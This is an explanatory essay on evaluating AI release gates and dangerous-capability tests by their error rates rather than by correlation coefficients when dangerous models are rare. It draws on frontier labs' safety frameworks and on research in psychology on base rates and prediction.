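# Judging AI Release Gates by Their Errors Instead of by Correlation When Dangerous Models Are Rare

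## Release gates and the four possible outcomes of a decision

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human guidance. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. A release gate is a rule that uses their results to decide whether to release or block a model. Because the results are imperfect evidence, a gate can block a safe model or release a dangerous one.

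People often judge a test by how strongly its scores correlate with the outcome it is meant to predict. Psychologists pointed out in the 1950s that this can mislead when the condition they are looking for is rare, because a test may correlate respectably with the condition and still lead to more wrong decisions than a policy that ignores the test. If few AI models are dangerous, release gates could have the same problem. Whether they do depends on what a gate decides and how often it decides wrongly.

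### From a threat model to a decision

A gate starts from a threat model, an account of who could cause what harm and how an AI model would help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, includes one about a "novice" with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI then derives a capability threshold from the threat model. A model crosses the threshold for the novice if it gives meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer.

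Nobody can directly observe whether a model has reached a capability threshold, so OpenAI uses tests as stand-ins. Its "scalable evaluations" are automated, and each has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance at which the model may have reached the capability threshold. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. "Deep dives" are slower and more expensive, and can involve laboratory studies, outside assessors, or specialists who try to extract harmful help from the model.

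OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. If the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the committee may end its review there, so a dangerous model with low scores can pass. To reduce this risk, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, gives it the best supporting software available, and treats the result as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could get the model to do.

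OpenAI also wants its evaluations to have "high precision and high recall", which are other names for positive predictive value and sensitivity, both defined below. The framework therefore already includes the idea that gates should be judged by their errors, but it sets no numerical target for either quantity.

OpenAI's assessment of its model Astra for cyberattack capability in the summer of 2026 showed how much judgment is needed to get from a score to a decision. The company reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold, the higher of its framework's two levels. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help.

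OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the testing that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI worried about contamination, since the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a new set from 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor. In expert-led assessments, it then found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that took control of the host computer. OpenAI weighed all of this evidence and concluded that Astra met the threshold.

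No single score determined the decision, so a count of a gate's errors has to cover the whole procedure, including the committee, and not only the benchmark.

### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

For OpenAI, crossing a threshold blocks release only until the safeguards are good enough. A model at the High level, which significantly increases existing risks, needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment. A model at the Critical level, which could open a new kind of threat, also needs them during development, and OpenAI's rules require it to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably capable model without similar safeguards, provided that overall risk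 does not meaningfully rise, that OpenAI says publicly what it is doing, and that it stays more protective than the rival.

A model can therefore meet the highest threshold and still be released. OpenAI released Astra, which had met that threshold, on September 3, after delaying parts of its development and strengthening its safeguards (*Safety overview*, 2026). The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company needed an approach that "extends beyond" the current text.

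Anthropic has moved further away from a fixed gate. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on a policy page updated on December 2.

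In the current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), most thresholds trigger safeguards and do not by themselves stop a release. Take a model that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's plan for such a model is to keep up a set of protections that includes automated filters on dangerous requests, access controls and security measures. It commits itself to delaying development and deployment in two situations only. Both concern "highly capable" models, which are those that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

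- Anthropic has, or is about to have, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own safeguards match theirs.

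The company's reason is that a developer who pauses alone may let developers with weaker protections set the pace. The company remains free to pause in other circumstances, and it paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. When the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve.

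Anthropic does not fix in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It dropped prespecified tests in 2024, saying they might miss emerging risks or be too conservative, so it was concerned about both kinds of error. That is a fair reason, but when the test and the standard of proof change from model to model, the error rate is hard to estimate because the decisions no longer come from a single gate.

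The threshold for automated AI research shows the difficulty. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out an earlier version of this threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective assessment than it would like. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November the company stated in an investor filing that it had met the current threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, but because a company can meet the threshold through expected progress, the threshold is not a test that each model passes or fails.

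Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is closer to OpenAI's. It defines critical capability levels, and the 2025 edition called for a safety case before the external launch of a model that reached one. A safety case is a detailed argument that safeguards have brought the risk down to a manageable level. Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the company has since added lower, "tracked" levels for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on its newest large model, assesses the model against both critical and tracked levels. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google at first withheld the model from the public.

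The companies set all of these rules themselves, but such frameworks have also shaped legislation. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that build on them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), has since outlined further legislation that would include risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing.

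### Counting the outcomes

Counting errors requires clearer categories than these frameworks offer. Here, each case is a model together with the safeguards and access its developer plans for it. The gate either releases this package or blocks it. If the developer holds the model back for a month to improve its safeguards, that counts as a block, and the improved version is a new case. A model counts as dangerous if releasing it with its planned safeguards and access would give someone, or the model itself, the means to cause severe harm, and it counts as safe otherwise.

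A release gate either blocks a model or releases it, and the model is either dangerous or safe, so there are four possible outcomes. Blocking a dangerous model and releasing a safe one are both correct. Blocking a safe model is a false positive, and releasing a dangerous one is a false negative, or miss.

Suppose a gate evaluates 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous and 990 are safe. It blocks 80% of the dangerous models (8) and releases the other 2. It also blocks 10% of the safe models (99) and releases the other 891. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

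| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocked** | 8 | 99 (false positives) | 107 |
| **Released** | 2 (false negatives) | 891 | 893 |
| **Total** | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Five rates describe the table:

| Rate | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, *b* | share of dangerous models among all that reach the gate | 10 / 1,000 = 1% |
| Block rate, *q* | share of all models that the gate blocks | 107 / 1,000 = 10.7% |
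| Sensitivity | share of dangerous models that the gate blocks | 8 / 10 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | share of safe models that the gate blocks | 99 / 990 = 10% |
| Positive predictive value | share of blocked models that are in fact dangerous | 8 / 107 ≈ 7.5% |

The base rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate are the inputs, and the other two follow from them. The gate blocks some dangerous models and some safe ones, so

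*q* = *b* × sensitivity + (1 − *b*) × false-positive rate = 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.107.

The positive predictive value is the dangerous part of that sum divided by the whole:

positive predictive value = *b* × sensitivity / *q* = 0.008 / 0.107 ≈ 0.075.

The false-positive rate is the share of safe models that the gate blocks. It is easily confused with the share of blocks that are mistaken. In the example, the false-positive rate is 10%, but 99 of the 107 blocks, or about 93%, are errors. The second figure is so much higher because there are so many safe models that a tenth of them far outnumber all the dangerous ones.

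The positive predictive value therefore depends on the share of incoming models that are dangerous as well as on the gate. If the same gate receives 1,000 models, of which 500 are dangerous, it will block 400 dangerous models and 50 safe ones, for a positive predictive value of 89%. A block is now probably correct, whereas in the earlier case it was probably wrong, even though the test and threshold are the same.

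A developer can reduce one type of error at the expense of the other by moving the threshold, the score at which the gate blocks a model. A lower threshold blocks more dangerous models but also more safe ones, while a higher threshold blocks fewer of both. Reducing both errors at once requires a better test.

At its current threshold, the gate in the example stops eight of the ten dangerous models and releases the other two. About 0.2% of the models it releases are dangerous, compared with 1% of the models it receives. It also holds back 99 safe models, more than twelve for every dangerous one it stops.

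## What a correlation with harm says about a test

In psychology, a test's validity coefficient is the correlation between its scores and the outcome it is meant to predict. Oh and Le, in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, trace this definition back at least to 1965 and recommend that personnel researchers keep using the coefficient. For a release gate, the scores would come from a dangerous-capability evaluation and the outcome would be severe harm.

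A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Several kinds of correlation exist, and they give very different values for the gate in the 1,000-model example.

### Four measures of the same gate

Pearson's r, the standard measure of correlation between two quantities, is the average product of their standard scores (the number of standard deviations each value is above or below its mean). Ideally the two quantities would be a model's evaluation score and the amount of harm it would cause if released. The example records only whether each model is dangerous, so r relates the evaluation scores to a variable that is 1 for dangerous models and 0 for safe ones.

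Phi is Pearson's r for two yes-or-no variables, here "blocked" and "dangerous". It needs only the four cells of the table. In the notation used here, the formula that Ekström (2011), in *The Phi-coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient, and the Pearson-Yule Debate*, derives is

phi = (share correctly blocked − *qb*) / √(*qb*(1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)).

The product *qb* is the share of models that would be both blocked and dangerous if the gate blocked models at random. In the example, the gate correctly blocks 0.8% of all models, and random blocking at the same rate would correctly block about 0.1%. Phi is therefore (0.008 − 0.00107) / 0.0308, or about 0.23.

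The latent correlation treats both yes-or-no variables as continuous quantities split at a cut-off. Suppose every model has an evaluation score and a degree of danger, and the two follow a joint normal distribution. The gate blocks the top 10.7% of scores, and the top 1% on the danger scale count as dangerous. Since 0.8% of models are both blocked and dangerous, the latent correlation is the correlation between score and danger that puts 0.8% of models above both cut-offs. Here it is about 0.70.

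People use the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for the same purpose as a correlation. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous model scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A useless test has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test has an AUC of 1.

One threshold gives only one point on the curve, so computing the area under it requires an assumption, here that the scores of safe models and of dangerous models both follow normal curves with the same spread. If 10% of safe models score above the threshold, the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above their mean. If 80% of dangerous models score above it, the threshold is 0.84 standard deviations below their mean. The two means are then 2.12 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d), and the area is about 0.93. Under the same assumption,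 Pearson's r between the scores and actual danger is about 0.21.

| Measure | What it relates | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | evaluation score and dangerous or safe | 0.21 |
| Phi | blocked or released and dangerous or safe | 0.23 |
| Latent correlation | assumed continuous score and assumed degree of danger | 0.70 |
| Area under the ROC curve | scores of dangerous models and scores of safe ones | 0.93 |

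All four values describe the same gate, and whether it looks weak or strong depends on which one a developer reports. By a common rule of thumb in psychology, a correlation of 0.10 is small, 0.30 is medium and 0.50 is large. By that rule, the gate's phi is below medium and its latent correlation is far above large. The area looks better still, since psychologists who study criminal risk already call an area of 0.71 large. *Comparing Effect Sizes in Follow-Up Studies* (Rice and Harris, 2005) has a table of equivalent values for the area, Cohen's d and r, so that readers can compare studies that report different measures.

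Statistical corrections can widen the gap further. Oh and Le defend an estimated correlation of 0.88 between mental ability and performance in highly complex jobs, up from 0.23 before correction. The corrections allowed for unreliable performance ratings and for researchers being able to observe only the people employers had hired.

### Why phi falls when danger is rare

Phi and the area differ so much mainly because only 1% of the models are dangerous. A little algebra turns the formula for phi into

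phi = (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × √(*b*(1 − *b*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))).

The first factor measures how well the gate separates dangerous models from safe ones. The second depends on how common dangerous models and blocked models are, and it shrinks when dangerous models are much rarer than blocked ones. In the following table, the sensitivity stays at 80% and the false-positive rate at 10%, and only the base rate changes.

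| Base rate | Block rate | Phi | Highest phi possible at these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 17% | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| 1% | 10.7% | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The area stays at 0.93 in every row because it compares dangerous models with safe ones and does not depend on how many there are of each.

Pearson's r between a score and a yes-or-no outcome behaves much like phi. McGrath and Meyer's *When Effect Sizes Disagree* gives an example in which two groups' means are 0.80 standard deviations apart, a large difference by convention. If the groups are equal in size, r is 0.37. If one group makes up 2% of the total, r is 0.11, which most readers would call small.

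One could instead adjust the conventions to the base rate. MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, lists adjusted benchmarks from McGrath and Meyer. When one group makes up 1% of the total, a separation of 1.01 standard deviations counts as small, 2.51 as medium and 4.02 as large. The example's separation of 2.12 is more than twice the usual threshold for "large" but is below "medium" on the adjusted scale.

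Canadian prison records show the same effect in real data. Between 1997 and 2012, officers scored 60,415 federal offenders on 109 yes-or-no items about their criminal history and the harm they had caused, and rated each offender's overall risk as low, moderate or high. How far an item's base rate was from 50% explained about two-thirds of the variation in the items' correlations with the risk rating. When fewer than 10% or more than 90% of offenders had an item on their record, its correlation rarely exceeded 0.20. For example, only 0.6% had a previous offence against a disabled or infirm victim. That item's correlation with the risk rating was just 0.06, but its area under the curve was 0.72. The areas also depended on the base rate, but much less. The ratings were officers' judgments, not records of later crimes, so these figures illustrate how the coefficients behave, not how well the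 officers predicted reoffending.

McGrath and Meyer do not conclude that one kind of measure is better. A rare condition is harder to pick out, and a coefficient that falls with the base rate reflects this. The area is more useful for comparing two evaluations that developers tried on different sets of models. But a developer who knows only that the area is 0.93 cannot tell whether most blocks will be right.

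### The ceiling on phi

Phi can reach 1 only if the gate blocks exactly as many models as are dangerous. The gate in the example blocks 107 models, of which at most 10 can be dangerous, so at least 97 of its blocks have to be mistakes. When the block rate is higher than the base rate, the ceiling is

highest phi = √(*b*(1 − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *b*))),

which gives 0.29 for the example. A gate with this block rate that missed no dangerous model at all would still have a phi of only 0.29. The example's 0.23 is therefore quite close to the maximum.

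One remedy is to divide phi by its ceiling. *On association coefficients for 2X2 tables* (Warrens, 2008) shows that this turns phi and several similar coefficients into Loevinger's H. H is 0.78 for the example and stays between 0.76 and 0.78 in all four rows of the table above. But H reaches 1 whenever the gate catches every dangerous model, even if it also blocks many safe ones.

The ceiling also makes phi a poor guide for setting the threshold. Suppose the developer keeps the same test, with its normal curves, but raises the threshold until the gate blocks only 1% of safe models. The gate now blocks about 10 safe models instead of 99, and catches about 4 dangerous models instead of 8. Phi rises from 0.23 to 0.35. A developer who chose the threshold by maximizing phi would prefer this gate, although it misses three times as many dangerous models. That may or may not be a good trade, but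 phi doesn't measure how serious each kind of error is.

### Is danger a matter of degree?

The latent correlation has no such ceiling, which is one reason the statistician Karl Pearson preferred it. He proposed it in 1900 and applied it to 2,081 smallpox patients. About 3% of the vaccinated patients died, compared with about 20% of the unvaccinated. Ekström reports a phi of 0.3 and a latent correlation of 0.6 for these data.

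Pearson's former student Udny Yule objected that no such categories represented a continuous quantity, writing that "all those who have died of small-pox are all equally dead". Pearson and his colleague David Heron replied that death and recovery roughly measure how severe the attack was, and that severity is continuous.

Both views have some force for AI models. The ability to help with a weapon surely comes in degrees, and OpenAI's thresholds divide a range of abilities. But the latent correlation also assumes that the joint distribution is normal, which hardly anyone can check in the far tail where the dangerous models are. This assumption matters, because if the base rate in the example rose to 50% and the gate kept its sensitivity and false-positive rate, the area would stay the same but the latent correlation would rise from 0.70 to 0.90. The two measures assume different relationships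 between scores and danger, and these cannot both be exactly right.

Ekström argues that the old dispute over the two coefficients was largely needless. For any given base rate and block rate, each value of phi corresponds to exactly one value of the latent correlation, and one is zero exactly when the other is. This correspondence holds, so the two coefficients always rank gates in the same order if the gates share both rates. It does not help compare gates whose rates differ.

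Ekström also points out that the latent correlation is 1 by definition if one of the error cells is empty. If the gate had caught all ten dangerous models, phi would have risen from 0.23 to 0.29, but the latent correlation would have jumped from 0.70 to 1, even though the gate would still have blocked 97 safe models. This problem becomes serious when danger is rare, because a developer who has seen only one or two dangerous models could easily get an empty cell by luck.

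### How little r tells about one model

A gate passes or blocks one model at a time, and even a high correlation leaves a lot of room for error in a single case. Gardner and Neufeld, in *What the Correlation Coefficient Really Tells Us About the Individual*, calculated how often people keep their relative position from one normally distributed variable to another. With a correlation of 0.50, someone in the top half on the first variable has a 67% chance of being in the top half on the second, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of 0.90, the figure is only 86%.

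Kennaway (1998) showed in *Population statistics cannot be used for reliable individual prediction* that being right 95% of the time about whether someone is above or below average requires a correlation of about 0.99. Correlations that high are rarely found in fields that routinely compute them.

Prediction is somewhat better at the extremes, where a gate has to work. Gardner and Neufeld found that someone in the top tenth on one variable has a 32% chance of being in the top tenth on the other if the correlation is 0.50, and a 47% chance if it is 0.70, compared with 10% by chance. So a very high evaluation score is evidence of danger even when the correlation is moderate, but at these correlations more than half of the models in the top tenth for evaluation score would not be in the top tenth for danger.

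Kennaway accepts that such predictions do better than chance on average, and that may be all that matters to an employer who hires thousands of people. An AI developer makes far fewer release decisions, and one of them could be catastrophic, so a good average is less reassuring.

### The best case for correlation

Under the right conditions, r nevertheless measures the average gain very well. Brogden (1949), in *A New Coefficient*, restated a result he had first published in 1946. He worked on personnel selection for the US Army and wanted to know how much of the possible benefit a test delivers.

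Suppose an employer hires the 30% of applicants with the highest scores on a test, and those scores have a correlation of r with later performance. If the relationship is linear, the average performance of the people hired, in standard scores, is r times their average test score. If scores and performance also have distributions of the same shape, the top 30% on the test are as far above the average score as the top 30% of performers are above the average performance. Hiring by the test therefore gives r times the gain from hiring the best performers. A test with a correlation of 0.50 gives half the gain of a perfect test, whatever share of applicants the employer hires.

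This is a strong defence, because it gives r a direct practical meaning. Oh and Le rely on it when they object to squaring r to get the "variance explained". Squaring the example's phi gives 5%, which sounds negligible, but under Brogden's conditions the benefit is proportional to r, not to its square. *The Usefulness of Selection Tests in College Admissions* (Beaton and Barone, 1981) used Brogden's interpretation to show how an admissions test affects the average later success of the students a college admits.

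Brogden knew that his two conditions often fail, so he also offered a coefficient, S, that does not require them. S is the test's gain over random selection divided by the gain that perfect selection of the same number of cases would achieve over random selection. The release gate blocks 107 models and catches 8 dangerous ones. Blocking 107 models at random would catch about 1.07 on average, and a perfect test would catch all 10. S is therefore (8 − 1.07) / (10 − 1.07), or about 0.78.

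That is the same number as Loevinger's H, and it is more than three times phi. S and phi differ because the gate blocks ten times as many models as are dangerous, so the two variables have different distributions. If the gate blocked exactly 1% of models, the distributions would match, and phi and S would be equal.

Brogden's argument applies only partly to release gates. It assumes that the number of selections is fixed, as when an employer with 30 vacancies has to choose 30 people. An AI developer has no quota of models to block, so it also has to decide whether to block any, and Brogden's ratio is not enough to decide that. The argument also assumes a linear payoff, in which each unit of the outcome is worth the same amount. With a yes-or-no outcome, this means treating every dangerous model as equally bad. If the outcome were the amount of harm, a few models might account for nearly all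 of it, and r could then be a poor estimate of the gain.

Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, had already shown that a test's usefulness to an employer also depends on the share of applicants who would be satisfactory anyway and the share the employer hires. They thought their colleagues were too pessimistic about tests. By a popular formula of the time, a correlation of 0.50 was only 13% as good as a perfect one. But if half of all applicants would be satisfactory and the employer hires the top 30% on a test with a correlation of 0.50, 74% of those hired will be satisfactory. If the employer hires only the top 10%, the figure is 84%.

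They published tables for many combinations of the three quantities, calculated from the joint normal distribution. Their r is therefore a latent correlation, meaning that it relates scores to a continuous level of performance, which the employer then divides into satisfactory and unsatisfactory.

The tables also work for a release gate if one reads "satisfactory" as "dangerous" and "hired" as "blocked". If the latent correlation is 0.70, half of all models are dangerous and the gate blocks the top 10% of scores, 95% of the blocks are correct. With the same correlation, this share (the positive predictive value) drops to 69% at a base rate of 20%, to 47% at 10% and to 29% at 5%, the lowest base rate in the tables. In the 1,000-model example, which also has a correlation of 0.70 but a base rate of 1% and a slightly higher block rate, it is 7.5%.

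### Getting the four cells back

Taylor and Russell needed a normal distribution to get from r to the share of correct decisions. With phi, the step is exact and needs no assumption about distributions. Multiplying both sides of the formula for phi by its denominator and adding *qb* gives

share correctly blocked = *qb* + phi × √(*qb*(1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)).

The first term is what a gate would achieve by blocking at random, and the second is what the test adds. In the example, the terms are 0.00107 and 0.00693, which add up to 0.008, or 8 models in 1,000. The other three cells follow by subtraction. Subtracting 0.008 from the base rate gives the 2 misses, and subtracting it from the block rate gives the 99 false positives. The remaining models are the safe ones that the gate releases.

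Correlation is therefore an incomplete measure of a gate, but not a wrong one. Phi, the base rate and the block rate together determine every error rate. The latent correlation can be used in place of phi if the normal distribution it assumes is a fair description.

Phi doesn't determine a gate's errors without the other two numbers. Suppose a second gate screens the same 1,000 models and also has a phi of 0.23, but blocks only 10 of them. By the same identity, it catches on average about 2 of the 10 dangerous models and blocks about 8 safe ones, while the first gate catches 8 and blocks 99 safe ones.

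## When a gate makes more errors than releasing every model

The gate in the 1,000-model example uses a test with an area under the ROC curve of 0.93, but it makes 101 wrong decisions (2 misses and 99 false positives). A developer who released all 1,000 models without testing them would make only 10, one for each dangerous model.

The case against judging gates by correlation rests on comparisons like this one. It has five steps:

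1. A gate exists to make decisions, so one should judge it by how many of its decisions are wrong.
2. If dangerous models are rare, a developer who ignores the test and releases everything is seldom wrong. The error rate of this release-all policy is equal to the base rate.
3. An imperfect test leads the gate to block some safe models. If safe models vastly outnumber dangerous ones, the gate can easily block more safe models than dangerous ones.
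4. In that case the gate makes more errors than the release-all policy, even if its scores correlate well with danger.
5. Correlation is therefore the wrong measure of a gate, and error counts should replace it.

Some psychologists have made the stronger claim that a test with a respectable correlation can do worse than deciding at random. This claim needs separate treatment because releasing every model is not a random decision.

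### Beating the base rate

Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, made the argument about psychiatric tests, which often had a cutoff score above which a patient received a diagnosis. If 90% of a clinic's patients recover, a clinician who knows only that base rate can predict recovery for everyone and be right 90% of the time. Meehl and Rosen called a test efficient only if it allowed more correct decisions than the base rate alone. They complained that most published tests were difficult or impossible to judge this way, partly because hardly anyone reported base rates.

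In the textbook chapter *Prediction*, Petersen adapts an example from their paper. The military tests 2,000 applicants to screen out those who would probably fail basic training. Of these, 100 would adjust poorly and 1,900 would do well. Using the test, the military rejects 86 of the 100, but also 422 of the 1,900. Its decisions are right for 78% of applicants, whereas accepting everyone would be right for 95%. The test has a phi of about 0.32, a medium correlation by the usual convention, but using it more than quadruples the number of errors, from 100 to 436.

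The condition for a release gate follows from looking at the models on which the two policies differ, which are the ones the gate blocks. When the gate blocks a dangerous model, it avoids an error that the release-all policy would make. When it blocks a safe model, it makes an error that the release-all policy would avoid. So the gate makes fewer errors in total only if it blocks more dangerous models than safe ones:

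*b* × sensitivity > (1 − *b*) × false-positive rate.

This is the same as requiring a positive predictive value above 50%. Solving for the base rate gives

*b* > false-positive rate / (sensitivity + false-positive rate).

For the example, that is 0.1 / 0.9, or 11.1%. For the military test, it is about 20.5%, roughly four times the actual base rate of 5%. (One can also turn the condition into a minimum for the likelihood ratio.)

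The next table keeps the example's sensitivity at 80% and its false-positive rate at 10% and changes only the base rate. All numbers are per 1,000 models.

| Base rate | Dangerous models blocked | Safe models blocked | Errors of the gate | Errors of release-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 101 | 10 |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 105 | 50 |
| 11.1% | 89 | 89 | 111 | 111 |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 120 | 200 |
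| 50% | 400 | 50 | 150 | 500 |

The gate's errors hardly change between the first row and the third, because most of them are safe models it blocks, and nearly all models are safe in each of these rows. The errors of the release-all policy grow in proportion to the base rate. At 1%, the gate makes more errors than the release-all policy mainly because so few models are dangerous.

### When a better test would not help

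At a base rate of 1%, only 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, so a gate that blocks 107 of 1,000 must block at least 97 safe ones. However good its test is, it makes far more errors than the 10 made by releasing every model. In general, a gate can make fewer errors than releasing every model only if it blocks fewer than twice as many models as are dangerous. Otherwise, at least half of its blocks are mistakes, even if the test ranks the models perfectly.

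The same condition can be written in terms of phi. A gate makes fewer errors than the release-all policy if

phi > (½ − *b*) × √(*q* / (*b*(1 − *b*)(1 − *q*))).

For the example, the right-hand side is 1.7, which no correlation can reach. If the gate blocked only 1% of models, it would need a phi of about 0.49 to make fewer errors than releasing every model. With a phi of 0.40, which lies between "medium" and "large" by the usual convention, it would block about 4 dangerous models and 6 safe ones. It would then make about 12 errors per 1,000 models, compared with 10 if every model were released. So the fourth step of the argument is correct and doesn't depend on a badly chosen block rate.

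### Violence and suicide

Predictions of violence among psychiatric patients show how close the comparison can be. Bokhari and Hubert (2018), in *The Lack of Cross-Validation Can Lead to Inflated Results and Spurious Conclusions*, reanalysed data on 939 patients discharged from hospitals in three American cities. During about twenty weeks of follow-up, 176 of them (18.7%) committed a violent act. Predicting that nobody would be violent therefore gives 176 errors.

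Bokhari and Hubert fitted a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to 31 variables such as prior arrests and drug abuse. For each patient, they counted only the votes of trees built without that patient's data. The model flagged 24 patients as violent, 10 correctly and 14 wrongly. It made 180 errors, 4 more than predicting no violence. After they dropped seven variables that seemed to contribute little, the model flagged 33 patients, 17 correctly and 16 wrongly. It made 175 errors, 1 fewer than predicting no violence.

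Both versions had an area under the curve of 0.75, which is large by the standards of criminal risk assessment, so the area did not show that only one of them met Meehl and Rosen's condition. A difference of a few patients is not good evidence that the revised model is better, especially since Bokhari and Hubert used the same patients to decide which variables to drop. Neither version found many violent patients, with the revised one finding 17 of 176.

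Bokhari and Hubert's study also shows that error counts can be as misleading as correlations. One decision tree misclassified only 8 of the 939 patients when they tested it on the data they had used to build it. In cross-validation, where they tested trees on patients not used to build them, the error rate was about 30%, much worse than predicting that no patient would be violent. A developer who sets a gate's threshold using a few past models and then counts its errors on those same models similarly risks underestimating its error rate on new models.

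Suicide is rarer than violence, and predictions of it fail the condition by a wide margin. Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017), in *Pokorny's complaint*, discuss a 1983 study in which 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were false positives, or 26 wrong predictions for every correct one. More than half of the suicides were in the low-risk group. Nielssen and colleagues report that all later studies of this type, including a large one of US soldiers, had similar results.

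They conclude that mental health services should try to give every patient an adequate standard of care instead of basing suicide prevention on risk assessments. AI developers could similarly apply the same strong safeguards to every model. Classification errors would then matter less, but the safeguards would have to be good enough for the dangerous models, and they would burden all the safe ones.

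### The claim about the GRE

In *Predictive validities*, Schonemann and Heene (2009) studied the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for applicants to graduate school in the United States, and concluded that it often leads to "more erroneous decisions than a purely random admissions policy would".

Schonemann and Heene also dispute the correlation itself. A 2005 report for the board that oversees the GRE found an average correlation of about 0.35 between applicants' verbal and quantitative scores and their later grades in graduate school. That figure was calculated from separate correlations for 19 departments, most with fewer than 50 students. Schonemann and Heene simulated this procedure with scores that had no relationship to grades. With 25 students per department, the average correlation was 0.27. When they pooled all the students and calculated a single correlation, it was 0.04.

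The reason is that the correlation uses the best-fitting combination of the two scores. In a small department, some combination will fit the grades by luck, and these fits do not cancel out because this kind of correlation cannot be negative. Schonemann and Heene preferred a value of 0.15, which other researchers had found in 1997.

They then asked how many decisions a test with this correlation gets right. In their example, 60 of 100 applicants would graduate if admitted, and the school has places for 30.

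| | Would graduate | Would not graduate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passes the test** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **Fails the test** | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Selecting by the test gives the right decision for 50 of the 100 applicants: the 20 who pass and would graduate, and the 30 who fail and would not graduate. Schonemann and Heene say that random admission would be right for 60, so they put the gain from the test at −10 percentage points.

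They repeated the calculation for three correlations, five shares of qualified applicants and five quotas, a quota being the share of applicants whom the school admits. These are some of their results, in percentage points:

| Qualified applicants | Quota | Gain if r = 0.50 | Gain if r = 0.30 | Gain if r = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 30% | 14 | 9 | 4 |
| 60% | 50% | 6 | 0 | −5 |
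| 60% | 30% | 0 | −6 | −10 |
| 70% | 50% | −6 | −12 | −16 |
| 70% | 30% | −17 | −21 | −24 |

The gain shrinks as the share of qualified applicants rises. When most applicants are qualified, it also tends to shrink as the school becomes more selective. If 70% are qualified, even a correlation of 0.50 produces a loss at almost every quota. These correlations are latent, so they would be smaller if expressed as phi. The two-by-two table above has a phi of only about 0.09.

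These figures are calculated from assumed base rates, not counted from actual admissions decisions. Schonemann and Heene say that a "cursory survey" of the literature suggests that more than half of applicants are typically qualified, but the result depends heavily on the exact share. In the table, a test with a correlation of 0.15 gains 4 or 5 points if half of the applicants are qualified and loses 5 to 10 if 60% are. Their value of 0.15 also comes from a study of grades, whereas their illustration is about graduating. The word "often" is therefore less well supported than it seems.

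### From applicants to AI models

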